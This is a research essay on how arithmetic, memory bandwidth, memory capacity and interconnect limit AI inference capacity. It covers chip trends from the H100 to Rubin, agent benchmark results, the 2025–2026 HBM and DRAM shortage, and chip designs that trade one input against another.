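Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* reports that as hardware became cheaper during the 1970s, software and other labour rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80%. The ratio of labour to hardware spending therefore rose 16-fold. If labour and hardware were used in fixed proportions (σ = 0), this would happen when hardware became 16 times cheaper relative to labour. If hardware became 32 times cheaper, the implied σ would be 0.2. The estimates are rough and concern people and machines, not parts of a chip, but they show how far a budget can shift in a decade when σ is low.

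### When the slow input speeds up

Output can grow at the rate of the fastest-improving input if the bottleneck input speeds up and overtakes the others in growth rate. Suppose bandwidth grows by 18% a year for five years and then by 35%, while arithmetic grows by 35% and then by 18%. In year six, bandwidth is still the bottleneck even though it is now growing faster, because arithmetic has built up a lead of almost twofold. Output therefore grows by 35% a year until the lead is gone at the end of year ten. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and output growth falls back to 18%.

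Improvements in hardware also come in steps, when a new type of memory or a larger rack goes on sale. If the binding input becomes k times as plentiful, output rises k-fold or until another input binds, whichever comes first. After ten years, our machine has 3.75 times as much arithmetic as its bandwidth can use. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore double output, but increasing it fourfold or tenfold would raise output only 3.75-fold.

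How long the faster growth lasts depends on how far the step overshoots. After a fourfold step, arithmetic would limit growth for only about six months before bandwidth became scarce again. After a tenfold step, output would grow at the faster rate of arithmetic for more than seven years. In both cases growth would then return to 18%, but output would be permanently higher than without the step. Such a step can make hardware progress look faster for a while without changing the long-run growth rate.

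With σ = ½, output jumps less and the effect lasts longer. Quadrupling bandwidth in year ten raises output about 2.5-fold and cuts bandwidth's share from 79% to 48%, roughly its starting level. The share then takes about another 17 years to reach 90%.

In a real machine, the next limit may be a third factor, such as communication delay, rather than either of the two inputs we have been comparing. In the earlier example of a GB200 rack serving V4-Pro to 256 users with short contexts, ten times the bandwidth would make generation only about four times as fast, because communication delay would then take up two-thirds of each step. A hundred times the bandwidth would make it about 4.6 times as fast, and after that only shorter delays would help much.

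## How fast have the inputs grown, and how fast has delivered capacity?

For decades, arithmetic speed per chip grew faster than memory or interconnect. Since 2022, the ranking of their growth rates has depended on the number format. Delivered capacity for AI agents has recently grown faster than arithmetic or memory, mainly because chips now work in larger groups.

### Growth per chip

Gholami and colleagues fitted trends to about 20 years of server hardware and found that peak FLOP/s rose 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. The total increases over the period were 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, respectively. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that across 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years.

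Both are now out of date, and Epoch AI's hardware database has since grown to over 180 accelerators, according to its *AI chips*. Comparing Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, with Rubin is a simple way to update the rates, but it gives the growth between two chips from one company rather than a fitted trend.

| Growth per year | Gholami and colleagues | Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 |
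|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 73% | 35% (32-bit) | 42% (16-bit), 72% (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 18% | 55% |
| Memory capacity | 41% | 19% | 38% |
| Link bandwidth | 18% | – | 26% (H100 to GB300) |

The two studies disagree most about arithmetic speed. Gholami and colleagues report a 60,000-fold rise in 20 years, while Epoch AI's rate would give only about 400-fold. Number format explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's trend holds the format at 32 bits and counts the gain from lower precision separately. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, so if Gholami and colleagues count each chip at its fastest format, the 400-fold rise becomes 6,000-fold. The remaining factor of ten probably comes from the sample. Their series starts with the R10000, a general-purpose processor from the 1990s, so it includes the one-off gain from moving to specialised accelerators.

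The memory estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth doubles every three to five years, and doubling every three years means growth of 26% a year, the same as Gholami and colleagues' rate.

Since the H100, bandwidth has grown much faster than either historical trend. It has also grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic, though not 8-bit. A forecast that extends the older gap between arithmetic and memory would therefore not match Nvidia's hardware since 2022.

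How fast link bandwidth has grown depends on which links one counts. Epoch AI reports that PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, or 12% a year. The H100's own links carry 900 GB/s, counting both directions, which is 28 times the 2011 PCI Express figure, or growth of 32% a year. Neither rate includes the move from linked groups of eight chips to groups of 72.

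### The world's stock

By Epoch AI's published rates, arithmetic has grown more slowly than bandwidth across the total stock. The world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, with a range of 4.0 to 4.5 in Epoch AI's sensitivity test.

The two series use the same sales data, but their growth rates are hard to reconcile with the chips people bought. An A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has about 2.04 TB/s of bandwidth and counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, or about 6.5 TB/s per H100-equivalent. The figure is 3.35 TB/s for an H100 and about 3.2 TB/s for a GB200. Replacing A100s with newer chips should therefore make total bandwidth grow more slowly than compute.

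We can check this by calculating both totals from the same rows. The table covers only Nvidia, because the sales data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start in 2024 and including them would create a false jump. It counts chips sold from 2022 onwards and uses Epoch AI's estimates to separate H200 sales from H100 sales.

| Nvidia chips sold by the end of | Compute (million H100-equivalents) | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | Memory capacity (thousand TB) |
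|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1.36 | 5.6 | 165 |
| September 2024 | 3.45 | 15.1 | 399 |
| Growth per year | 4.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.9-fold |

On matching data, bandwidth grew more slowly than compute, and memory capacity grew more slowly still. The gap between Epoch AI's two published rates therefore probably reflects a difference in period or method, and it isn't good evidence that compute has become the slowest-growing input.

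The order reversed from January to September 2024, when bandwidth rose 2.7-fold and compute 2.5-fold. An export rule caused the reversal by leading Nvidia to design the H20, a chip for China with reduced arithmetic performance. The H20 supplied 27% of the new bandwidth but only 5% of the new compute.

A rougher estimate covering all manufacturers suggests that bandwidth has again grown more slowly than arithmetic capacity since September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s made up about 40% of the world's arithmetic capacity in late 2025, which implies a total of about 21 million H100-equivalents. Its estimate of total bandwidth is 68–75 million TB/s, or a little over 3 TB/s per H100-equivalent, compared with 4.4 for Nvidia's chips in September 2024. Rubin will probably lower the ratio further if arithmetic is measured at 8 bits, where it has 2.2 TB/s per H100-equivalent.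 At 16 bits it has 4.8, so bandwidth could instead grow faster than arithmetic capacity.

The bandwidth series also leaves out chips that keep their data in on-chip memory. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chip has no HBM but can move data at 150 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for a B200. Both series count chips shipped, some of which may not be running yet.

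Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### A 25-fold gain from 2.5 times the arithmetic

Li's Inference Performance Index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agentic work. The index is a model, so a ratio this large needs a plausibility check.

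We can test this with the earlier calculation for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, using requests with 128,000 tokens of context and filling each chip's memory. The model's 800 GB of weights don't fit in a server of eight H100s, so it needs two servers. Each of the 16 chips holds 50 GB of weights, which leaves 30 GB for KV caches. Each H100 generates about 2,900 tokens per second, while each GB300 in a 72-chip rack generates about 35,000, or 12 times as many. The calculation leaves out communication, which would widen the gap because the H100s have to exchange data over the slower network between servers.

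It is tempting to divide the 12-fold gain among the inputs, but the answer depends on the order in which one upgrades them:

| Upgrade from H100 to GB300 | Gain if bandwidth comes first, then capacity, arithmetic and group size | Gain if group size comes first, then arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth × 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Capacity × 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic × 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
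| Group of 16 to group of 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| All four | 12 | 12 |

Joining 72 chips accounts for most of the gain if it is counted before the upgrades to each chip's memory and bandwidth, and for almost none if it is counted after them. This is because a larger group frees memory and bandwidth on each chip, which has much the same effect as adding more of both. Group size and memory are therefore close substitutes here, even though each complements arithmetic.

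Lower-precision arithmetic could raise output further. The calculation uses 8-bit arithmetic speeds for V4-Pro, but a GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits. If all the arithmetic could run at that speed, output would rise another 1.8-fold, to about 22 times the H100's, before memory traffic became the limit. That is an upper bound because attention needs higher precision.

The hardware and this one model give a ratio between 12 and 22, before counting any difference in software or communication. That makes Li's 25 plausible for agentic work, but a smaller model that fits easily on a few H100s would give a much lower ratio.

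### What agent benchmarks have measured

Three benchmarks now replay the work of AI agents on real hardware. In *AA-AgentPerf*, Artificial Analysis counts how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt while meeting targets for output speed and time to first token. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes replays based on Claude Code sessions that users agreed to share. The replays omit the text but keep the request lengths, timing and amount of repeated context. MLPerf Endpoints, from MLCommons, combines coding with office workflows and also checks the quality of the output.

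In the MLPerf Endpoints data, the median agent context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to Nvidia (2026). Most of each request is already in a cache, so performance depends on storage and request routing as well as the chip. SemiAnalysis therefore keeps its older tests with fixed prompt lengths as a cleaner measure of the chip itself.

| Comparison | Benchmark and model | Reported gain |
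|---|---|---|
| H200 to GB300 | AA-AgentPerf, V4-Pro | Up to 20 times the agents per megawatt |
| H200 to GB300 | AgentX, V4-Pro | Up to 15 times the output per megawatt |
| H200 to GB300 | AgentX, Kimi K3 | Up to 80 times the output per megawatt |
| GB300 to Rubin | AgentX, V4-Pro | Up to 30 times the output per megawatt |
| GB300 to Rubin | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | Over 10 times the output per kilowatt |

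The AA-AgentPerf result and the AgentX results in the table come from Nvidia, which credits the 72-chip group for part of the AA-AgentPerf gain. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed the AA-AgentPerf benchmark with Nvidia. Nvidia has an interest in choosing the comparison that most favors its newest product, and "up to" means that the gain is smaller in other conditions.

The step from GB300 to Rubin seems the hardest to reconcile with the claim that slow inputs hold back output. Memory capacity per chip stayed at about 288 GB, while bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, 8-bit arithmetic throughput 3.5-fold and 4-bit throughput 2.3-fold. Yet Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports up to 30 times the output per megawatt and a 35-fold reduction in the cost per token.

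In the MLPerf runs, the GB300 and Rubin systems both had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second on average. MLCommons has verified the GB300 results, but the Rubin results are provisional.

| Kimi K3 run | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens/s per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Tokens/s in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Time to first token for the slowest 10% (seconds) | At least 2.3 | At least 4.7 |
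| Power (kW) | 60 | 101 |
| Tokens/s per chip | 46 | 1,294 |
| Tokens/s per kW | 37 | 410 |

Rubin produced 11 times as much per kilowatt and 28 times as much per chip. But the GB300s were serving only one request per chip, which is extremely inefficient. They were apparently near this setup's maximum speed per user, which left almost no room to batch requests. Nvidia reports that Rubin was only three to five times as fast per user across three models when both systems served the same number of requests. That is much closer to the difference between the chips.

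### Why the required speed can inflate the gain

A small calculation shows how a modest hardware improvement can produce a 30-fold gain. Suppose a decode step takes a + b·B milliseconds, where a is the time that doesn't depend on the number of requests, such as reading the weights, and b is the time each request adds. If users need a new token every T milliseconds, the machine can serve

B = (T − a)/b

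requests. Now make everything 2.5 times as fast, so that a and b both fall to 40% of their old values. If f is the required speed as a share of the old machine's maximum, so that f = a/T, the new machine can serve

(2.5 − f)/(1 − f)

times as many requests at the same speed.

| Required speed as a share of the old machine's maximum | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
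| 90% | 16 times |
| 95% | 31 times |
| 100% | No limit |

Nvidia measured its 30-fold gain on AgentX at 160 tokens per second per user. The formula shows that a gain of that size doesn't require any input to have improved 30-fold, though it doesn't prove that measuring at this speed explains the whole gain. It also explains how output could rise so much with the same memory capacity. A machine near its speed limit serves so few requests that much of its memory can stay empty, so capacity doesn't limit its output.

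The H200 comparisons also depend on the speed target. A server of eight H200s needs 21 milliseconds to read all of V4-Pro's weights, so a large batch can't run faster than 48 tokens per second per user without speculative decoding. A GB300 rack reads them in 1.4 milliseconds. A target just below 48 tokens per second would make the rack look far better than the server, while a target of 10 would bring the ratio between the two systems much closer to the ratio between their chips.

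*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), as summarized on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, reports that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as older Hopper chips, such as the H100, depending on the required speed. At high speeds per user, the racks' throughput was up to about 100 times that of a well-tuned H100 system. But their advantage shrank at the very highest speeds, because batches were so small that the work stayed within eight chips.

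### Gains from software

The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that software changes alone doubled Nvidia's throughput on the same machines. With more than a hundred sessions running, doubleAI's tuned software for B200s doubled the speed per user compared with vLLM. AgentX prompted over 50 changes to open-source serving software in its first few months.

A factor of two is nearly as large as the difference in bandwidth between one Nvidia generation and the next, and it can skew a comparison in either direction. A new chip may look better than it is if the company tunes its software for the new benchmark but doesn't update the old chip's results. It can also look worse than it is, because engineers have had years to optimise for the old chip. Comparing the chips using the best current software for each is fairer, though the result still combines the effects of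 silicon and tuning.

### Does the minimum rule fit?

In a May 2026 analysis of inference, Epoch AI projected growth of 3.4 times a year for both short and long contexts. It held the model fixed, assumed every chip was installed in a 72-chip rack, and used the minimum rule, under which the slower-improving of arithmetic and bandwidth eventually limits growth.

Li later combined the index with chip sales to estimate that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If this is roughly right, the minimum rule was wrong for that year, since it would have predicted growth of at most 2.6-fold. Bandwidth growth can't explain the difference either, because even Epoch AI's high trend rate is 4.1-fold a year.

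The rule failed because it assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The weights break this assumption because they take up a fixed amount of memory and traffic before the machine serves anyone. In the V4-Pro example, going from an H100 to a GB300 raises usable memory per chip 3.4-fold, from 80 GB to 268 GB. But the space left for caches rises 8.6-fold, from 30 GB to 257 GB, because each chip in the larger group also holds fewer weights. Output can therefore grow faster than any of the chip's own specifications.

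A change in the mix of chips is enough to produce world growth of this size. Suppose that GB300s deliver ten times as much agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit compute as H100s, in line with Li's index, and that every chip outside the large racks is an H100. If the racks' share of world compute rises from 20% to 44%, average capacity per unit of compute rises 1.8-fold, which is the ratio of 4.6 to 2.6. These shares are only illustrative, but they show that growth from this source is limited, because moving all the remaining compute into such racks would raise average capacity only by another factor of two.

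Rubin doesn't seem to repeat the jump. In the V4-Pro example with full memory, it would produce about 2.5 times as much per chip as a GB300 if the main attention step runs at 16 bits, and 3.5 times as much if everything runs at 8 bits. Neither gain exceeds Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in 8-bit arithmetic. At 11 GB of weights per chip, using a larger group of chips would save little more.

For models of today's size, the minimum rule should therefore work better over the next few years than it did in the year Li measured. Larger models could change that. A model with ten times V4-Pro's weights would occupy 111 GB on every chip in a 72-chip rack, and using larger groups of chips would again raise output faster than the chips themselves improve.

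## How quickly can spending and new chip designs relieve the lagging input?

Spending relieved a shortage of chip packaging in little more than a year. Memory has been the scarcest component of AI chips since 2025, and its supply is slower to expand because a new factory takes at least two years. New chip designs can reduce the need for HBM, but each gives up something else.

### Memory's share of chip costs

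If memory lags arithmetic and the two are complements, the Baumol effect predicts that memory makes up a growing share of AI chips' cost. Epoch AI estimated component costs for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The ranges assume that one component's cost is at one extreme and all the other components' costs are at the opposite extreme.

| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
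|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| Logic (the processor itself) | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
| Other parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The two ranges for memory overlap, but an error in the estimated price of HBM would probably shift both in the same direction, so the increase is more certain than either level. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion.

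Memory spending per dollar of logic rose 1.3-fold in 21 months. This is close to the 1.27-fold rise the theory predicts if σ were 0 and the arithmetic and bandwidth a dollar buys had grown at their historical rates of 35% and 18% a year.

The match is probably a coincidence, because memory per chip didn't lag in these years. From the H100 to the B300, memory bandwidth per unit of 8-bit arithmetic rose by about 5%, and memory capacity per unit rose by about half. Buyers with a fixed workload would have bought less memory per unit of arithmetic as memory became more expensive relative to arithmetic. The increase suggests that workloads came to need more memory, or that the H100 had too little to begin with. The cost shares also can't be split between capacity and bandwidth, since every HBM stack supplies both.

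### More memory per chip, or higher prices?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rising share to chips with more memory. The B300 has 288 GB for its two processor dies, or 144 GB per die, compared with 80 GB for the H100's single die. At a constant price per GB, switching completely from the H100 to the B300 would raise memory spending per die by 80%, more than enough to explain the 1.3-fold rise.

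However, Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth also rose, both by 35% between 2023 and 2025. For DDR4, an ordinary kind of computer memory, both prices fell by about half from 2022 to 2025. The rise in HBM prices could also explain the change in shares without any change in the chips.

HBM spending rose about 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. If prices rose by about 16% in that year, which is half of the two-year increase, the volume rose about 2.3-fold. Through the end of 2025, then, most of the extra spending went to more memory rather than higher prices.

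In 2026, the extra spending on memory mostly went to higher prices. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, and DRAM is also the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint Research estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bits shipped rose only about 4%. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts the quarter's revenue at more than $192 billion.

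DRAM that once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2, and the price of HBM4, the memory in Nvidia's Rubin, is heading towards $4. At that price, the 288 GB on one Rubin chip would cost about $9,200. The research firm TrendForce expects $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The chip's memory would then cost $6,900 to $12,700.

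Slow technical progress can't explain a price rise this fast. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of HBM, made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). That 80% margin means customers paid about five times the company's operating costs. New factories or a fall in demand could remove most of that profit.

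The shortage comes on top of a long-term slowdown in DRAM capacity growth. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of DRAM chips used to quadruple every three to six years, but that quadrupling from 2014's 8-gigabit chips will take more than ten. That means growth has fallen from at least 26% a year to less than 15%. They expect HBM to keep getting more expensive relative to ordinary memory in the long run, although prices of both surged in 2026. If they are right, memory's share of costs will stay high even after the shortage ends.

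TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter, calls logic and memory "perfect complements" and attributes the shortages to this. The sharp rise in memory prices is consistent with a low σ, since buyers who could easily replace memory with arithmetic would have done so. But demand for AI was also growing rapidly, so we can't determine σ from prices alone.

HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because ordinary memory revenue grew faster than HBM revenue. If HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year from Epoch AI's estimate of $9.5 billion, its share fell from about 22% to 10%. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, reported in July that the two companies were using spare capacity to make ordinary server memory while still delivering the HBM they had promised.

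AI buyers are partly competing with themselves for silicon wafers. Agents need ordinary servers as well as accelerators, and moving idle KV caches out of HBM increases demand for ordinary memory, which draws on the same wafer supply as HBM.

### How long new supply takes

In 2025 the four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. A designer that wanted more logic could outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity, while more HBM or packaging required new capacity.

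Packaging shows how quickly this can go. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, also joins them to HBM on a thin layer of silicon. The industry estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* give its capacity for this work:

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. That constraint eased during 2025 as packaging capacity nearly doubled, and packaging's share of component costs fell. HBM then became the main bottleneck.

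Manufacturers can make more HBM by converting production lines for ordinary DRAM. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain that the main obstacle is a shortage of tools for making the vertical wires that run through each chip in a stack. These wires take up space, so SK Hynix fits 0.16 gigabits of HBM3 on a square millimetre, compared with 0.296 gigabits of DDR4.

Stacking wastes more silicon because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of stacks with eight bonds work, 89% with 12 and 85% with 16. A bit of 12-layer HBM therefore needs about 2.1 times as much silicon as a bit of ordinary memory. If HBM makes up a tenth of all DRAM bits, tripling it only by converting existing production would cut the world's output of ordinary memory by nearly half.

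The alternative is to build factories. Each one costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the American think tank CSIS. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives a minimum of two years. SK Hynix's HBM plant in Indiana won't start volume production until the third quarter of 2029, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

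| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Making the processor, before the finished chip ships | 10–16 weeks |
| Packaging it with HBM | About 8 weeks |
| Doubling packaging capacity | About 1 year |
| Next generation of HBM | 1–3 years |
| New memory factory | At least 2 years, often 3 or more |

SK Hynix has brought forward its planned site at Yongin in South Korea by 12 years, but warned that even this wouldn't meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). The company now expects shortages until 2030. It has an interest in saying so, because customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts at high prices. Investors have the opposite worry, that heavy spending could produce too much memory (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

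Memory makers have been through many cycles in which high prices led to overbuilding and then collapse, which helps explain why they don't build faster. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, only about half of its operating profit for a single quarter. Long contracts shift some of the risk to customers. These contracts now typically last three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Epoch AI reports that some customers have even offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

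More money could pay for more memory factories, but it can't shorten construction by much. By the time memory supply catches up with demand, another input may be scarce. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as chips such as Rubin move to a newer manufacturing process and AI takes a larger share of total production.

### Chips designed around the scarce input

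Designers have mostly dealt with scarce memory bandwidth by adding more and faster HBM. Bandwidth per chip rose 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin, because the number of stacks rose from five to eight, a factor of 1.6, and bandwidth per stack rose 3.6-fold.

Adding stacks is getting harder. Patel and colleagues explain that HBM has to sit right beside the processor, and usually only two of the processor's four edges are free. Making each stack faster adds bandwidth more slowly but more steadily. Ma and Patterson's figures for six generations of HBM show bandwidth per stack rising 16-fold from 2013 to 2026, or 24% a year.

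**On-chip memory.** Groq and Cerebras tried to avoid HBM by keeping all data on the processor. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need more than 3,000 of Groq's chips just to hold its weights. Ma and Patterson think the idea was plausible when the companies started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the memory. A design that takes years to develop may no longer suit its intended workload when it is finished.

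Zhao and Liu expect prefill and decode to use different accelerators, and point to the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip on Nvidia's roadmap. Prefill needs little bandwidth if the machine processes several prompts together, so a prefill chip could use slower, cheaper memory and leave the HBM for decode. But specialised chips, like separate machines, can sit idle when the mix of work changes.

**Companies can design separate chips for training and inference.** Inference chips have traditionally been smaller versions of training chips. When Ma and Patterson wrote their paper, nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. Google has since split its TPUs into training and inference versions. The inference chip can then have more memory and faster links relative to its arithmetic speed, and Google avoids paying for memory that the training chip doesn't need. But Google has to design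 two chips, and it can't move machines between training and inference as freely.

Larger scale-up domains, which are groups of chips joined by fast links, reduce the memory each chip needs, but copper cables limit how far those links can reach. Zhao and Liu expect optical links to expand these domains further and to let operators put processors and memory in separate units. An operator could then add memory to a system already in use instead of waiting for the next generation of chips. This would work well only if optical links came close to the bandwidth and energy efficiency of connections inside a chip package.

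### Four proposals for memory and links

Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research, all aimed at memory or latency rather than arithmetic.

**High-bandwidth flash** stacks flash memory, the kind used for long-term storage, in the same way as HBM. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a typical HBM4 stack. It would match the HBM4 stack's read speed of 1.6 TB/s but use up to twice the power. Flash wears out with frequent writes, so it suits model weights and reference documents but not KV caches.

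Two such stacks could hold all of V4-Pro. But reading 800 GB from them takes about a quarter of a second, so a machine with only those two stacks could serve a large batch at just four tokens per second per user. High-bandwidth flash would be more useful as an addition to HBM. Moving the weights to flash would free 37% of each chip's usable HBM for caches in a server with eight B300s, but only about 4% in a rack of 72, where each chip holds a smaller share of the weights. Flash is therefore mainly a substitute for using a large group of chips.

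Flash also responds slowly, taking microseconds to return data. Because V4-Pro can't choose its experts early, a wait of 1–10 microseconds in each of 61 layers would add 0.06–0.6 milliseconds per token. This delay hardly matters for bulk work but could more than double the time per token for a single user on the fastest hardware.

**Processing near memory** puts small processors on separate dies close to the memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Putting processors inside the memory die itself would give five to ten times the usual figure, but software would then have to divide the model into pieces of 32–64 MB that rarely need to communicate, compared with 16–32 GB for near-memory designs.

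**3D stacking** places processors and memory on top of each other, so data can travel through the whole surface instead of along the edges. The simplest version puts processors in the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which cuts power two- to threefold but leaves bandwidth unchanged. A custom design could raise bandwidth too. Heat is the main problem, because a stack has less surface through which to release it. One solution is to run the processors more slowly, which gives up arithmetic capacity that decode often can't use.

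**Low-latency links** would reduce the number of hops between chips, even if that lowered bandwidth. Network switches can also add up partial results as they pass through, as some Nvidia switches already do, and chips can put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson suggest using an old or made-up value when a message is late, if the answers remain good enough.

| Design | Input it favours | What it gives up |
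|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Bandwidth, latency | Capacity |
| Prefill chips | Arithmetic | Flexibility, bandwidth |
| Larger scale-up domains | Interconnect, memory per chip | Money and power for links |
| High-bandwidth flash | Capacity | Fast responses, frequent writing |
| Processing near memory | Bandwidth per watt | Simple software |
| 3D stacking | Bandwidth, power | Arithmetic speed, easy cooling |
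| Low-latency links | Latency | Some link bandwidth |

No design improves every input, as we would expect if engineers have to give up some of one input to get more of another. A new technology such as 3D stacking could still let them improve one input without sacrificing others.

### The case for a brake on AI progress

One view is that slow factories limit how fast AI can improve, however good software becomes, because the slowest input holds back progress.

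AI may soon speed up chip design. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, point out that AI changes over months and hardware over years, and they want AI tools at every stage of design to close the gap. Their target is a 1,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training and inference in ten years, which means roughly doubling efficiency every year. But even a design finished overnight would take months to manufacture, and its memory would have to come from existing factories. Most of the factories that could supply memory before 2029 are already under construction or planned.

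In the meantime, AI companies can get a limited amount of extra memory by taking it from other users. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will use 50–70% of all memory chips made in 2026. If data centres took everything that now goes into phones, PCs and cars, their supply would be only 1.4 to 2 times as large. That increase is less than one year of growth at the recent rate for HBM.

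AI models can also be redesigned to need less memory. DeepSeek shrank its KV cache 437-fold in under three years, much faster than anyone could build factories. Smaller models also keep catching up with older, larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, so it expects the largest models to become more expensive. It doesn't expect ordinary users to lose ground, because efficiency gains should soon let small models match today's best ones.

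Patel and colleagues doubt that such savings last. They argue that developers use every increase in memory to build larger models with longer contexts, until memory is scarce again. Their argument supports the view that memory will stay the bottleneck, but AI can still improve rapidly while memory is scarce, because the larger models are better.

### The case for a sudden jump

The opposite view is that if memory is holding back machines that already have plenty of arithmetic units, relieving that same shortage would put the idle units to work at once. Epoch AI notes that capacity can grow as fast as bandwidth until all of those units are in use.

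Software can relieve the lagging input fastest, because an operator can install it on every machine within days. Hardware takes longer, because nobody can add HBM to a finished chip. But new chips spread quickly. If the world's stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old at the end. A better design could therefore raise total capacity over a year or two.

New chips can also make old ones more useful. In the earlier example with an 8-billion-weight model, an H100 spends 0.15 seconds reading an 8,000-token prompt and 0.39 seconds writing 1,000 tokens. If chips with more memory bandwidth took over the writing, the H100 could read 3.6 times as many prompts. Doing the writing for one H100 would take about two H20s, so this gain also requires buying a lot of memory.

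The main reply is that a jump in performance ends once the idle arithmetic units are in use, or earlier if interconnect or power becomes the limit. The possible gain is large for machines serving a few users but small for those that already run large batches.

### Training runs, agents and speed

The two arguments have different force depending on what kind of AI progress we have in mind.

**The size of training runs.** Arithmetic is the main limit in pretraining, so faster memory would speed it up only slightly. It would help reinforcement learning more. If generating answers takes 35% of total training time, as in the earlier example, doubling memory bandwidth would make training about 1.2 times as fast, and unlimited bandwidth would make it about 1.5 times as fast.

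A memory shortage can still shrink training runs by reducing the number of chips that companies can build. If the supply of HBM were fixed and a designer cut the memory on a training chip from 288 GB to 192 GB, the same supply would be enough for 1.5 times as many chips, with 1.5 times the total arithmetic capacity. The gain would be smaller if packaging, logic or the extra traffic between chips became the limit. Designers can therefore partly work around a memory shortage for training, but not for long-context inference.

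**The number of agents at once.** Here the brake has the most force, because agents with long contexts need both memory capacity and bandwidth. A GB200 rack can run about 2,550 V4-Pro agents with a million tokens of context each, at 220 tokens per second. We can repeat that calculation with more memory:

| Change to the rack | Agents at once | Tokens/s per agent | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
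| None | 2,550 | 220 | 1 |
| Twice the capacity | 5,300 | 130 | 1.2 times |
| Twice the capacity and bandwidth | 5,300 | 210 | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited bandwidth and capacity, no delay | Any number | Falls as agents are added | 2.1 times |

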